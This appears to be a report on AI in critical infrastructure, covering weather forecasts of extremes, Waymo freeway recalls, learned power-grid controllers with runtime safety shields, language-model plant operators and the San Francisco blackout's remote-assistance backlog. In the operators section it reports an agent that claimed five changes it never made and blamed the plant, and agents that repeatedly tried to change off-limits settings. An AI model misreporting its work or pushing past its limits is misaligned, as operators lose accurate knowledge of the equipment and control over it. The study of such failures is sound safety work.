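FourCastNet is an early model, and the 2025 experiment tested only cyclones. Zhang and colleagues tested several AI models on a wider set of events, the points over land in 2020 where temperature or wind broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month. These included 162,751 heat records. Across all weather, most of the AI models beat HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For the record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast range. The AI models'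 errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if a soft cap held their forecasts near the old maximum.

A later paper, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), attributes much of that gap to how researchers score the forecasts. Scoring only the occasions when a record fell favours a model that predicts records too often, because its false alarms aren't counted. Zhang's team had anticipated this objection, and HRES also did better on checks that count false alarms. But when Biegert and colleagues compared HRES with three AI models using several scores, HRES tended to do better when they scored only actual records, and the AI models generally did better on scores that cover all forecasts with extra weight on extremes. The AI models' errors on extremes were mostly misses, while those of HRES were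 mostly false alarms.

The misses occur partly because the AI models in these tests give a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30 percent chance of 42°C and a 70 percent chance of 36°C, that average is 37.8°C. With an old record of 40°C, the forecast shows no new record, even though the model may have captured the 30 percent risk correctly.

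A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 percent for WeatherGen. The AI ensembles also gave more accurate probabilities, and they outperformed the physics-based ensemble in every region.

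The size of the AI models' lead depends on how the comparison is made. A simple statistical correction cut the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9 and 16 percent, although the AI models stayed ahead on broader scores. All the ensembles missed far more records when measured against thermometers at weather stations, with the AI models missing 50 to 52 percent and the physics-based one 62 to 63 percent. The study covers one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since upgraded its ensemble.

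AI models forecast the position of tropical cyclones better than their peak winds. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts for 41 storms from 2025. WeatherNext 2 (technical name FGN) predicted the storm's location better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of them. But WeatherNext 2 and a second AI model both underestimated peak winds, and the ECMWF ensemble was closer to the actual values. A utility needs forecasts of both path and peak winds to prepare for downed power lines.

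Different training data can fix much of this weakness. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained a model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Its five-day forecasts had an average position error of 230 kilometres, against 370 for ECMWF's ensemble. It also forecast wind speed better than a specialised American physics-based model. For rapid intensification, when winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day, it raised a standard score from just under 0.3 to 0.5. The score is correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events, so at 0.5 there are still about as many false alarms and missed events combined as correct warnings. The US National Hurricane Center began using the model's forecasts in 2025.

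By late 2026, the best AI models forecast record heat and cyclone tracks better than physics-based models, so the claim that AI cannot forecast extremes no longer holds. The result of the 2025 experiment still stands for events with no equal in the training data. Wessel and colleagues say their findings do not rule out a weakness on such events, and they suggest more experiments that remove extremes from the training data.

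### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

When Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, one of its engineering directors noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company paused freeway rides and recalled all 3,871 of its cars. According to the recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars may not have recognised the construction zone, or may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car could recognise the closure and enter it anyway.

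Freeway rides resumed in July after a software update, but the problem returned in the autumn. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

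Waymo counted eight cases of its cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report in Tiền Phong that describes the company's later recall filing. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the cars' operating scope to keep them away from such lanes, but three more cars entered a coned-off work zone on 9 November. Excluding closed lanes from the operating scope can prevent these entries only if the car or the company already knows that the lane is closed.

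On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on California freeways, calling the operation an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order has no end date, and before it is lifted Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets but kept running on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

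*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerns the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other followed a crash in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car recognised the officer's signal and stopped, but its software did not keep obeying the signal once passing vehicles hid the officer from view, and the car drove on and collided with another vehicle. Waymo had finished updating the cars for this fault by 6 November.

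Across its driverless miles, however, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes and 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The 11 closed-lane entries caused no collisions or injuries, so they do not affect those figures. Even a serious danger to road crews would not appear in the figures until a car hit someone. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, and a fair comparison would require knowing how often. The injury record is good evidence that the cars drive more safely than people overall, but the DMV had reason to act on a specific hazard that had returned after a fix.

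### How novelty detectors work

A novelty detector tries to recognise an unfamiliar input before the system acts on it. One common method measures the input's distance from the training data. To catch unusual combinations, the distance has to take account of how the variables normally move together. For two readings, the Mahalanobis distance, d, does this:

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Here a and b are how far each reading is from its average, in standard deviations (a measure of normal spread), and r is the correlation between them. Suppose a pump's water flow and power use have a correlation of 0.9. On a busy day both might be 2 standard deviations above average, which gives a distance of about 2.1. If power is 2 above average while flow is 2 below, the distance is 8.9. Each reading is equally far from its average in both cases, but a pump that uses a lot of power to move little water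 probably has a fault.

The calculation depends on which variables go into it. A camera image contains millions of numbers, so detectors often measure distance between features that a neural network extracts from the image. If the network never learned a feature that separates a line of cones closing a lane from cones along the roadside, the two scenes can look almost the same to the detector. The detector also would not help if a car recognises a closure but gives too much weight to another hazard.

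Sometimes a network fails to predict an unfamiliar event from input that looks ordinary. In the 2025 cyclone experiment, half of the test forecasts began a day before the storm passed the 988 hPa limit, when its pressure was still within the range of the training data. Checking that pressure would not have flagged the input, yet the networks trained without strong storms made large forecast errors.

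Another approach is to train several models from different random starting points and compare their answers. Plentiful training data make the models agree, but their answers can diverge where data are sparse, so wide disagreement serves as a warning.

This method misses errors that the models share. For Hurricane Lee, which reached Category 5 in 2023, Sun and colleagues ran the five networks trained without strong storms from 51 slightly different starting conditions. All 255 forecasts showed the storm weakening at first and its central pressure staying above 980 hPa for five days, so their agreement was misleading. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that different AI models tend to err on the same record-breaking events, perhaps because they share training data.

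Models of different kinds make better checks on one another. Alet and colleagues found that the errors of WeatherNext Cyclones were at most slightly more similar to those of physics-based models than those models' errors were to each other, and often less similar. Adding it to the hurricane centre's usual blend of models cut errors in storm position by 28 percent on average. A simple hydraulic calculation could provide a similar check on a pump controller.

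### Stopping or carrying on

Operators have to turn a detector's score into a decision. Weather forecasters use this rule: take precautions if the probability of the event is greater than C/L, where C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it would prevent. If switching the pump controller back to its old fixed rules costs £200 in extra electricity, and an empty tank would cost £20,000, the waterworks should switch whenever the risk of an empty tank is above 1 percent.

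Small probabilities are hard to estimate. An ensemble of 50 forecasts cannot show a risk between zero and 2 percent, because each forecast is 2 percent of the total. AI models run fast enough to produce far larger ensembles. Alet and colleagues found that when a precaution costs a thousandth of the possible loss, an ensemble of 1,000 forecasts made seven days ahead is worth more than one of 50 made five days ahead. Converting a novelty score into a probability of harm, however, requires past examples, which are scarcest for the events that the detector should catch.

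The rule also assumes that a safe precaution exists. The waterworks can go back to its old controller, but a grid operator cannot pause the grid while engineers study an odd reading. A car that stops in a freeway lane obstructs the traffic behind it, and stopping can cause trouble even on city streets, as when Waymo cars shut down during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Making a detector more sensitive lets fewer wrong actions through but causes more unnecessary stops. Better detection reduces both errors, but at any given level of accuracy the operator has to decide which error to accept more often.

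## AI that chooses control actions on the power grid

Even when its sensors are accurate and the weather is ordinary, a grid controller can cause a blackout by choosing an action that keeps every line within its limits but leaves the grid unable to survive the next fault.

### How operators keep a grid running

Operators decide how much power stations generate, but they can't choose the route the power takes. Ergür, Lindberg and Miller (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis*, set out the equations that determine it. In a simplified grid with no losses and the same voltage everywhere, the flow on a line is

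flow = b × sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

Here b measures how easily the line carries power. The difference between the voltage angles θ₁ and θ₂ measures how far the alternating voltage at one end runs ahead of the voltage at the other. Lines that join the same two points have the same angle difference, so they share the power in proportion to b. If one line has twice the b of the other, 180 megawatts (MW) splits into 120 and 60. With a limit of 100 MW per line, the first line is overloaded by 20 MW while the second has 40 MW to spare.

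An overloaded line heats up and sags, and protective equipment disconnects ("trips") it. Its power immediately shifts to other lines, which may then trip too.

Operators can relieve an overloaded line by redispatch, which changes how much each power station generates, or by load shedding, which cuts off customers. They can also switch lines in and out of service, which is cheap but has less obvious effects. Suppose power travels from A to C both directly and through B, and the line from B to C is overloaded. Disconnecting the line from A to B forces all the power onto the direct route, which may have room for it.

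Operators also prepare for faults in advance. Under the N-1 rule, a grid with N elements in service must stay within its limits after the sudden loss of any one of them, such as a line, transformer or generator. Software checks this by removing each element in turn from a model of the grid and recalculating the power flows. After a real loss, operators adjust the grid until it could survive another.

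Checking every pair of losses is much harder than checking each loss alone. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) uses a test grid with 46 lines, which has 46 possible single-line outages but 1,035 pairs. A grid with 10,000 lines would have about 50 million pairs.

### An action that breaks no limit

Suppose three identical lines together carry 180 MW to a city, and each has a limit of 100 MW. An AI controller disconnects one to save wear on the line's equipment. Later, lightning disables another.

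| | Before the lightning | After the lightning |
|---|---|---|
| All three lines in service | 60 MW on each | 90 MW on each of the two left |
| Controller has opened one line | 90 MW on each | 180 MW on the last line, which trips |

The controller's action left both remaining lines at 90 percent of their limits, which would not have set off an overload alarm, but it removed the margin that would have kept the city supplied. In *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) simulate cascades in which an overloaded line's chance of tripping rises from zero at its limit to 100 percent at one and a half times its limit. Under that rule, the last line, at 180 percent of its limit, would be certain to trip.

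An N-1 check would have rejected the action. With three identical lines that can each carry 100 MW, the grid can lose one and still supply 200 MW. With two, it can lose one and still supply only 100 MW. The controller could therefore open one of the three lines at night, when the city uses 80 MW, but not when it uses 180 MW. An automatic controller makes this check only if engineers build it in, and on a large grid that could require simulating thousands of outages for every action it considers.

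### How controllers learn in Grid2Op

Much of the research on learned grid controllers grew out of a series of contests, Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). The French transmission operator RTE created the contests, which required a new simulator, Grid2Op, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020).

A training episode covers a stretch of simulated time, usually divided into five-minute steps. At each step, the controller receives data such as line loadings, generator outputs and demand, and picks an action. The simulator calculates the new power flows, trips lines that stay overloaded and returns a reward. The episode ends early if the grid collapses.

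The 2019 contest used a grid with 20 lines, 11 loads and 5 generators. The winning team first trained its program to imitate good decisions. By 2020 the grid had 59 lines, 37 loads and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). Researchers from the technology company Baidu, who had no expertise in power systems, won a later contest, according to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021).

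Successful entries soon added simple safeguards to the neural network. One 2019 program acted only when line loadings passed a warning threshold, and all later solutions have used a similar rule, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026). Early programs also simulated several of the neural network's highest-ranked actions before choosing one. A controller adapted from the 2023 winner also includes safety rules of thumb, and *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses it as a strong comparison.

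The usual measure of success is how long the simulated grid survives. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a neural network controller completed 37 of 100 three-week episodes. A decision tree (a set of branching rules) trained to imitate the network completed 59. With no control actions, the grid lasted about five and a half days on average. In one episode that the tree completed, it briefly pushed a power line above 120 percent of its limit, but a survival score would still count that episode as a full success.

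### What an average reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning maximizes the average total reward over its training episodes, and a policy with a high average can still cause a rare disaster. Suppose that opening one of the city's three lines saves £50 a day. The chance that one of the other two fails on a given day is 1 in 10,000, and the resulting blackout costs £300,000. The expected cost of the blackout is therefore £30 a day, so a controller rewarded for saving money does better on average by £20 a day if it opens the line.

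A larger penalty for the blackout changes what the controller learns only if the fault occurs during training. If the reward function prices the blackout at £3 million, the expected cost becomes £300 a day, and the controller should leave the line in service. But there is a 90 percent chance that the fault never occurs in 1,000 simulated days, and the average then contains no blackouts to which the penalty could apply.

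Engineers can force faults into training episodes far more often than they occur in reality. This should help the AI handle those faults, but training can't cover every combination of faults, demand and weather. Ergür and colleagues list rare but critical faults among the reasons reinforcement learning remains hard to deploy on real grids.

### What a runtime shield can catch

A runtime shield is designed to block unsafe actions when the controller proposes them, rather than relying on the reward to train the controller to avoid them. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests one in Grid2Op. The shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98 percent of its limit, the shield blocks the action and the controller does nothing.

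Malik compared an ordinary learned controller with a two-level one, in which an upper level proposes changes to the grid's layout and a lower level carries them out. Malik trained both on a small grid with 14 substations, then tested them on that grid in normal operation (30 episodes) and with forced line outages (20 episodes), and on a larger grid with 59 lines that was not used in training. Each episode lasted at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours at five minutes a step.

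| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal operation | Ordinary, no shield | 164 | 92% | Not reported |
| | Ordinary with shield | 188 | 89% | Not reported |
| | Random actions with shield | 102 | 96% | Not reported |
| Small grid, forced outages | Ordinary, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| | Ordinary with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
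| | Two-level with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Ordinary, no shield | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| | Shield without two-level control | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| | Two-level, no shield | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| | Two-level with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

The clearest evidence that the shield helps comes from the forced outages, where it tripled the ordinary controller's survival time. Peak loading still averaged 114 percent, well above the shield's threshold, probably because a shield can block a harmful action but cannot undo an overload that the outage itself causes. Doing nothing is also unsafe when the grid needs a quick remedy.

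The two-level controller survived every step of the outage test, but its shield intervened only once every four episodes, so the result was probably due mostly to the controller. Malik reports no outage test of the two-level controller without a shield, which would have shown whether this is true. A variant with a stricter filter also survived all 200 steps, with no vetoes.

The paper also includes no comparison with a controller that always does nothing. Such a controller could do well because, according to the paper's appendix, the only available actions were to do nothing or to disconnect one line.

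Malik presents the large-grid result as evidence that the method works on unfamiliar grids without retraining. But the ordinary controller with no shield also survived all 200 steps on that grid, with almost the same peak loading as the full system, and the paper reports no forced outages there. In another test on an unfamiliar grid, the two-level controller lasted 190 steps on average.

The paper also gives the loading threshold as 100 percent in one place and 98 percent in another, describes two different replacements for a vetoed action, and still contains a drafting note about missing charts. The results are encouraging for shields in general, but the exact numbers deserve little weight until someone repeats the experiment.

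A shield of this design would also have approved the fatal action in the three-line example, because one step after the controller opens the line, the other two are at 90 percent, below the threshold. To catch the problem, the shield would also have to simulate the loss of each remaining line. Malik suggests looking several steps ahead, which would help with overloads that build up slowly but not with a lightning strike that the simulation leaves out.

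A shield's reliability also depends on how accurately it models the grid. In these tests, the shield could use the same simulator that calculated the outcome. Malik notes that a shield on a real grid would need a fast and reliable approximation instead.

### Learned controllers that limit cascades

AI can also stop a blackout from spreading. Zhou and colleagues point out that successive waves of outages in real cascades are typically 10 to 20 minutes apart, which gives a fast controller time to act. They trained an AI controller to open lines deliberately during simulated cascades on standard test grids of 14 and 118 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect). They first taught it to do nothing, then let it learn when acting was better.

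In 1,000 simulated cascades on the 118-bus grid, the controller clearly reduced line outages compared with no action. Load shedding fell only slightly, partly because the reward gave it less weight. Load shedding matters more to the public than line outages because it means people lose power. Zhou and colleagues recommend a fast check of the AI's high-stakes actions before they take effect.

In *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems*, Sami, Biswas and Naeini (2026) compared six learned controllers with no control, random switching and a fixed rule. They trained each controller on 400 cascades and tested it on 100 others, all of which began with two random line failures. The best controller, Graph PPO, reduced the number of lines lost by 15.7, 20.5 and 14.5 percent on grids of 39, 57 and 118 buses.

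The two smaller grids lost fewer lines on average with each of the six controllers than with no control. The results on the largest grid, which has 186 lines, were much less reassuring. In the table below, DQN, A2C and PPO are standard learning methods, and the "Graph" versions also take account of which lines are connected. Lost lines include those the controller opened on purpose.

| Method on the 118-bus grid | Average lines lost | Lost load compared with no control |
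|---|---|---|
| Graph PPO | 87.4 | −4.8% |
| No control | 102.3 | – |
| PPO | 104.4 | −2.1% |
| Graph DQN | 105.9 | +3.5% |
| Graph A2C | 106.7 | −2.1% |
| DQN | 107.4 | +6.4% |
| A2C | 115.8 | +7.3% |
| Random switching | 128.9 | +20.4% |
| Fixed rule: open the line whose loss least affects others | 152.8 | +23.9% |

The grid lost more lines under five of the six learned controllers than with no control, and three of those five also cut off more load. All six trained on the same scenarios for the same number of passes. A utility that chose PPO because it had worked on the smaller grids could have made cascades on the larger grid slightly longer. The simulation was also simplified, with approximate power flows and only one line tripping at a time.

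*Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (Liu and Tian, 2026) reports stronger results with a different design. The model predicts what would happen over the next five steps after each possible action. The controller carries out the one with the best predicted outcome, observes the result and predicts again. It can change generation or reconnect lines but cannot disconnect them.

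In 90 test episodes on Grid2Op's 14-substation grid, a controller that planned with a learned model cut the share of episodes ending in collapse from 53.3 percent with no action to 12.2 percent, and the share with cascades from 51.1 to 7.8 percent. Planning with the true simulator instead did only slightly better, at 11.1 and 6.7 percent. The controller caused no collapse in the 42 episodes that the grid would have survived without action, but with so few episodes, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 7 percent.

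One of Liu and Tian's examples also shows why a learned predictor might make a poor shield. A line was at 180 percent of its limit, and reconnecting another line was the only available action that would prevent a cascade. The model correctly ranked this action first, but predicted a peak loading of 173 percent when the true figure was 87. A controller that used the ranking would choose the right action, but a shield that rejected any action with a predicted loading above 100 percent would block it.

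Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances*, studied the seconds after a fault, before operators can respond. Their controller changes how easily selected lines carry power, the b in the flow equation. In a simplified British grid with 54 buses, it reduced frequency swings by about 53 percent on average across 105 single-line faults, compared with no control. It made one minor fault slightly worse. They trained the controller on the same faults, so the result gives little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar faults or several at once.

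These studies provide good evidence that learned control can limit cascades, at least in simulation. But they compare it with no control, which is a weak baseline because real grids have operators and automatic emergency schemes. A utility would need to know whether the AI improves on those.

### Language models as operators

Some researchers now give such decisions to language-model agents, which read data, call simulators and propose actions in text. Mylonas and colleagues tested how well these agents find dangerous combinations of outages. On a grid with 46 lines, each agent could simulate 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs of lines and then had to name the 20 worst.

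Across eight versions of the grid, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found an average of 30 percent of the worst 20 cases. A simple rule that started with the most heavily loaded lines found 52 percent, and random selection found 8 percent. Three smaller open models did no better than random selection. None of the language models tried to reduce the danger by changing power generation, although they had a tool for it. The test measured only line overloads and islanding (part of the grid becoming cut off), not voltage problems, and newer models may do better.

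An agent reaches what Mylonas and colleagues call a "false-safe" conclusion when it treats a dangerous case as secure without evidence. In a control room, this could cause the same harm as the three-line controller, because operators who believe the grid can survive a fault have no reason to restore the missing margin.

Language models did much better in a simulated chemical plant. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, had them supervise the plant's ordinary control loops. They could adjust set points within limits, switch on ready-made protective functions or order a shutdown. The control loops alone kept the plant within its safety limits in 24 of 39 runs, compared with all 39 when Anthropic's Sonnet-5 supervised them with high reasoning effort.

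The plant's own advanced control system also succeeded in all 39 runs, and a scripted table of rules did as well as the model on safety. The model was better at diagnosis, identifying the cause in all 15 runs where basic control would have failed, compared with 2 for the rule table. Alhazmi did not compare the model with human operators.

Across four versions with different models or settings, 3 of 156 runs ended in an emergency shutdown. In one, GLM-5.2 misdiagnosed a harmless disturbance as a serious fault, and its corrections drained a vessel until the plant shut down. A checker had approved each of these corrections because it evaluated them one at a time, much as a one-step shield would. The models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that required no action, but of those 42, only this GLM-5.2 run ended in a shutdown.

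*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes language-model agents that adjusted real industrial equipment through a safety layer. The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it, mostly because the agents tried to change a setting that was off limits for that run. The agents still achieved their target in 12 of 14 runs. In one run, an agent reported five changes over more than three hours in which it had issued no commands. When it noticed that the setting had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. An operator relying on the agent's reports would have been misinformed about the state of the equipment.

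*OperAItor* (2026), an agent for chemical plants, has stricter limits. It may change targets but not protection thresholds, and it can't bypass the independent shutdown system. Its designers warn that an action can pass their interface check and still fail to prevent a shutdown.

### What control rooms use today

The grid controllers and agents in these studies all ran in simulation. Real control rooms use AI for forecasting, such as predicting solar power in Britain. Ergür and colleagues list other uses from the research literature, including detecting faults, estimating the state of the grid from measurements and assessing its stability.

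*Grid-Mind* (2026) describes language-model agents for grid operations as at an early stage. It presents an agent that studies whether new power stations and other projects can safely connect to the grid. The similarly named *GridMind* (2025) presents a system that uses a language model to plan the work but takes every number from established software. The system can also test the loss of each transmission element in turn, which is known as an N-1 check. Both systems produce analysis for people to use, so a suggestion to open a line can still go through an N-1 check before anyone acts on it.

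## When people are the backup

Many AI systems in infrastructure rely on a person as backup, who approves risky actions, responds to the software's queries or takes over the controls. One event can leave so many machines needing help at once that the staff cannot keep up. People who supervise reliable automation also gradually lose some of the skill and attention they need when it fails.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

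When a Waymo robotaxi's software has low confidence about a situation, it can request advice from a pool of remote assistance staff, who view the scene on a screen. They don't steer the car, and the software can reject their advice.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote assistance to confirm it can go, and waits for the answer. The company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and they had worked in smaller outages.

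Waymo (2026) described what happened next in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals failed as early as noon, and for several hours the cars coped without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual level. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for them. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back to depots.

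Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They had 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The stops averaged about two per car, and the figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in SFCTA's summary is a count of stops.

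Waymo had at first refused to release the figure, calling it a trade secret, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported. When Waymo released it, the company said that some of the stops happened away from dark signals and were due to congestion, other people's erratic driving or routine events such as a crowded merge.

The city's evidence is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which covers the fire, police and emergency departments as well. It documents three cases in which a Waymo car got in the way of the fire department:

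- At 2:20 pm, the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it so that other units could get in.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called the company's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At about 5:40 pm, a car blocked a unit on its way to a fire in Chinatown. A dispatcher who called about it was still on hold at 5:53.

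The hotline was a second human backup, and it became overloaded on the same evening as the first. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie ended up texting the locations of stuck cars to Waymo's chief executive, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). In June 2025, dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response.

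The city counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides. A suspension stops new trips, but cars already on the street still have to leave it. A company manager told a city hearing that Waymo's usual protocol is to let passengers finish their journeys, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site.

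Neither side's numbers measure exactly how much harm the cars did. The city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved stuck cars, while Waymo knew of two. SFMTA says its records undercount the problem because staff were too busy to write reports. It also acknowledges that the cars' effect is hard to separate from that of the blackout, which raised emergency calls by about 40 percent. The ambulance delay is much easier to attribute to a car, since the car was in the way and the city has the times of the calls.

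### How the queue builds up

A simple model shows how a team that copes easily on most days can fall far behind. Suppose 829 cars each meet a dark traffic signal every two minutes of driving and request help each time, 70 staff are on duty, and each request takes one of them a minute.

If the cars request confirmation at 5 percent of dark signals, each drives for 40 minutes between requests and then waits one minute. About 20 cars across the fleet are stopped at any moment, and 50 of the 70 staff have nothing to do.

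Now suppose the cars request help at 40 percent of signals, so each drives for only five minutes between requests. Answering every request immediately would take 138 staff. The 70 on duty can answer 70 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer every 829 ÷ 70 = 11.8 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and stands still for the other 6.8. At any moment, about 480 cars are stopped.

| Share of dark signals where a car asks | Driving time between requests | Cars stopped at any moment | Length of each stop |
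|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 min | 20 | 1 min |
| 10% | 20 min | 39 | 1 min |
| 15% | 13.3 min | 58 | About 1 min |
| 20% | 10 min | 129 | 1.8 min |
| 30% | 6.7 min | 362 | 5.2 min |
| 40% | 5 min | 479 | 6.8 min |

The staff reach their limit when cars request help at about 18 percent of signals. More requests only make the staff busier until that point, after which each extra request lengthens the queue. Doubling the share from 15 to 30 percent multiplies the number of stopped cars by six. A manager watching only the stopped cars would see little change until shortly before the limit. The number of free staff would give an earlier warning.

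### How closely the model fits the evening

Only two of the model's inputs are reported figures, the 829 cars and the 70 staff. The time between signals, the minute per request and the shares are assumptions. The 829 cars may also not all have been in the area at the same time.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 people on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That figure is from 17 February 2026, so it gives only a rough guide to staffing for San Francisco in December. If staff were divided in proportion to cars, 829 cars would get about 19 people, who would be fully occupied even at the 5 percent rate. Waymo's agents work as a common pool, so San Francisco could have drawn on more than its share, but other cities needed some of them too.

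Other reported figures suggest that the model overestimates the workload. At the assumed rate, 829 moving cars would pass 7,000 dark signals in about 17 minutes, but Waymo counted only a little more than 7,000 in the whole day. Spread evenly over the six hours before the suspension, that is about 20 a minute, which 20 staff could confirm if each took a minute. The assumed minute per request may also be too long. In its reply to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo said that cars wait an average of "a matter of seconds" for an answer. If each request took ten seconds, 70 staff could keep up even if every car asked at every signal.

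The real backlog therefore probably had causes that the model leaves out. Requests came in a burst, and a crowded junction in the dark may take longer to judge than a routine question. Stopped cars also create work. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noted that images from that evening showed some robotaxis blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. He also speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would explain.

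Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing how often the cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven driverless vehicle companies the office questioned refused to disclose this.

### Staffing for a normal day

Call centres usually plan their staffing with a formula called Erlang C. It gives the probability, P, that a caller has to wait:

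P = W / (S + W), where W = (Aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − A)

N is the number of staff. A is the average number of staff the calls would keep busy, which is calls per minute multiplied by minutes per call. S is the sum of Aⁱ / i! for i from 0 to N − 1.

At the 5 percent rate in the model, A is about 20. The formula gives a 21 percent chance of waiting with 25 staff and a 2.5 percent chance with 30. A company that followed the formula could reasonably decide that 30 people were enough and that employing 70 would waste money.

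But the formula assumes that calls arrive independently and at a steady average rate. In a blackout, hundreds of cars send requests at the same time for the same reason. Once A is greater than N, the formula no longer applies, because the staff can never catch up.

Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, warned of this 17 months before the blackout. If every vehicle in the United States were driverless and needed five minutes of help once per 397 hours of driving, about 19,000 remote operators working in shifts could support the whole country. But Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at any moment. If they all needed a remote driver at once, the city would need nearly eight times that national workforce.

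In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied requests that arrive in batches. In their design, a car that expects trouble ahead sends several possible versions of the scene to different people, so that an answer is ready by the time it gets there. They found remote support much more efficient than a safety driver in every car. But each batch comes from a single car, so the result does not cover a city-wide surge. Asking ahead would shorten each stop on an ordinary day, but in a blackout it would multiply the tasks when staff are scarcest.

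One answer is to hire more people. After the blackout, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, as Cyprus Mail reported in *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). But a larger team costs more, and in the model, one large enough for the 40 percent rate would leave more than 100 people idle at the 5 percent rate.

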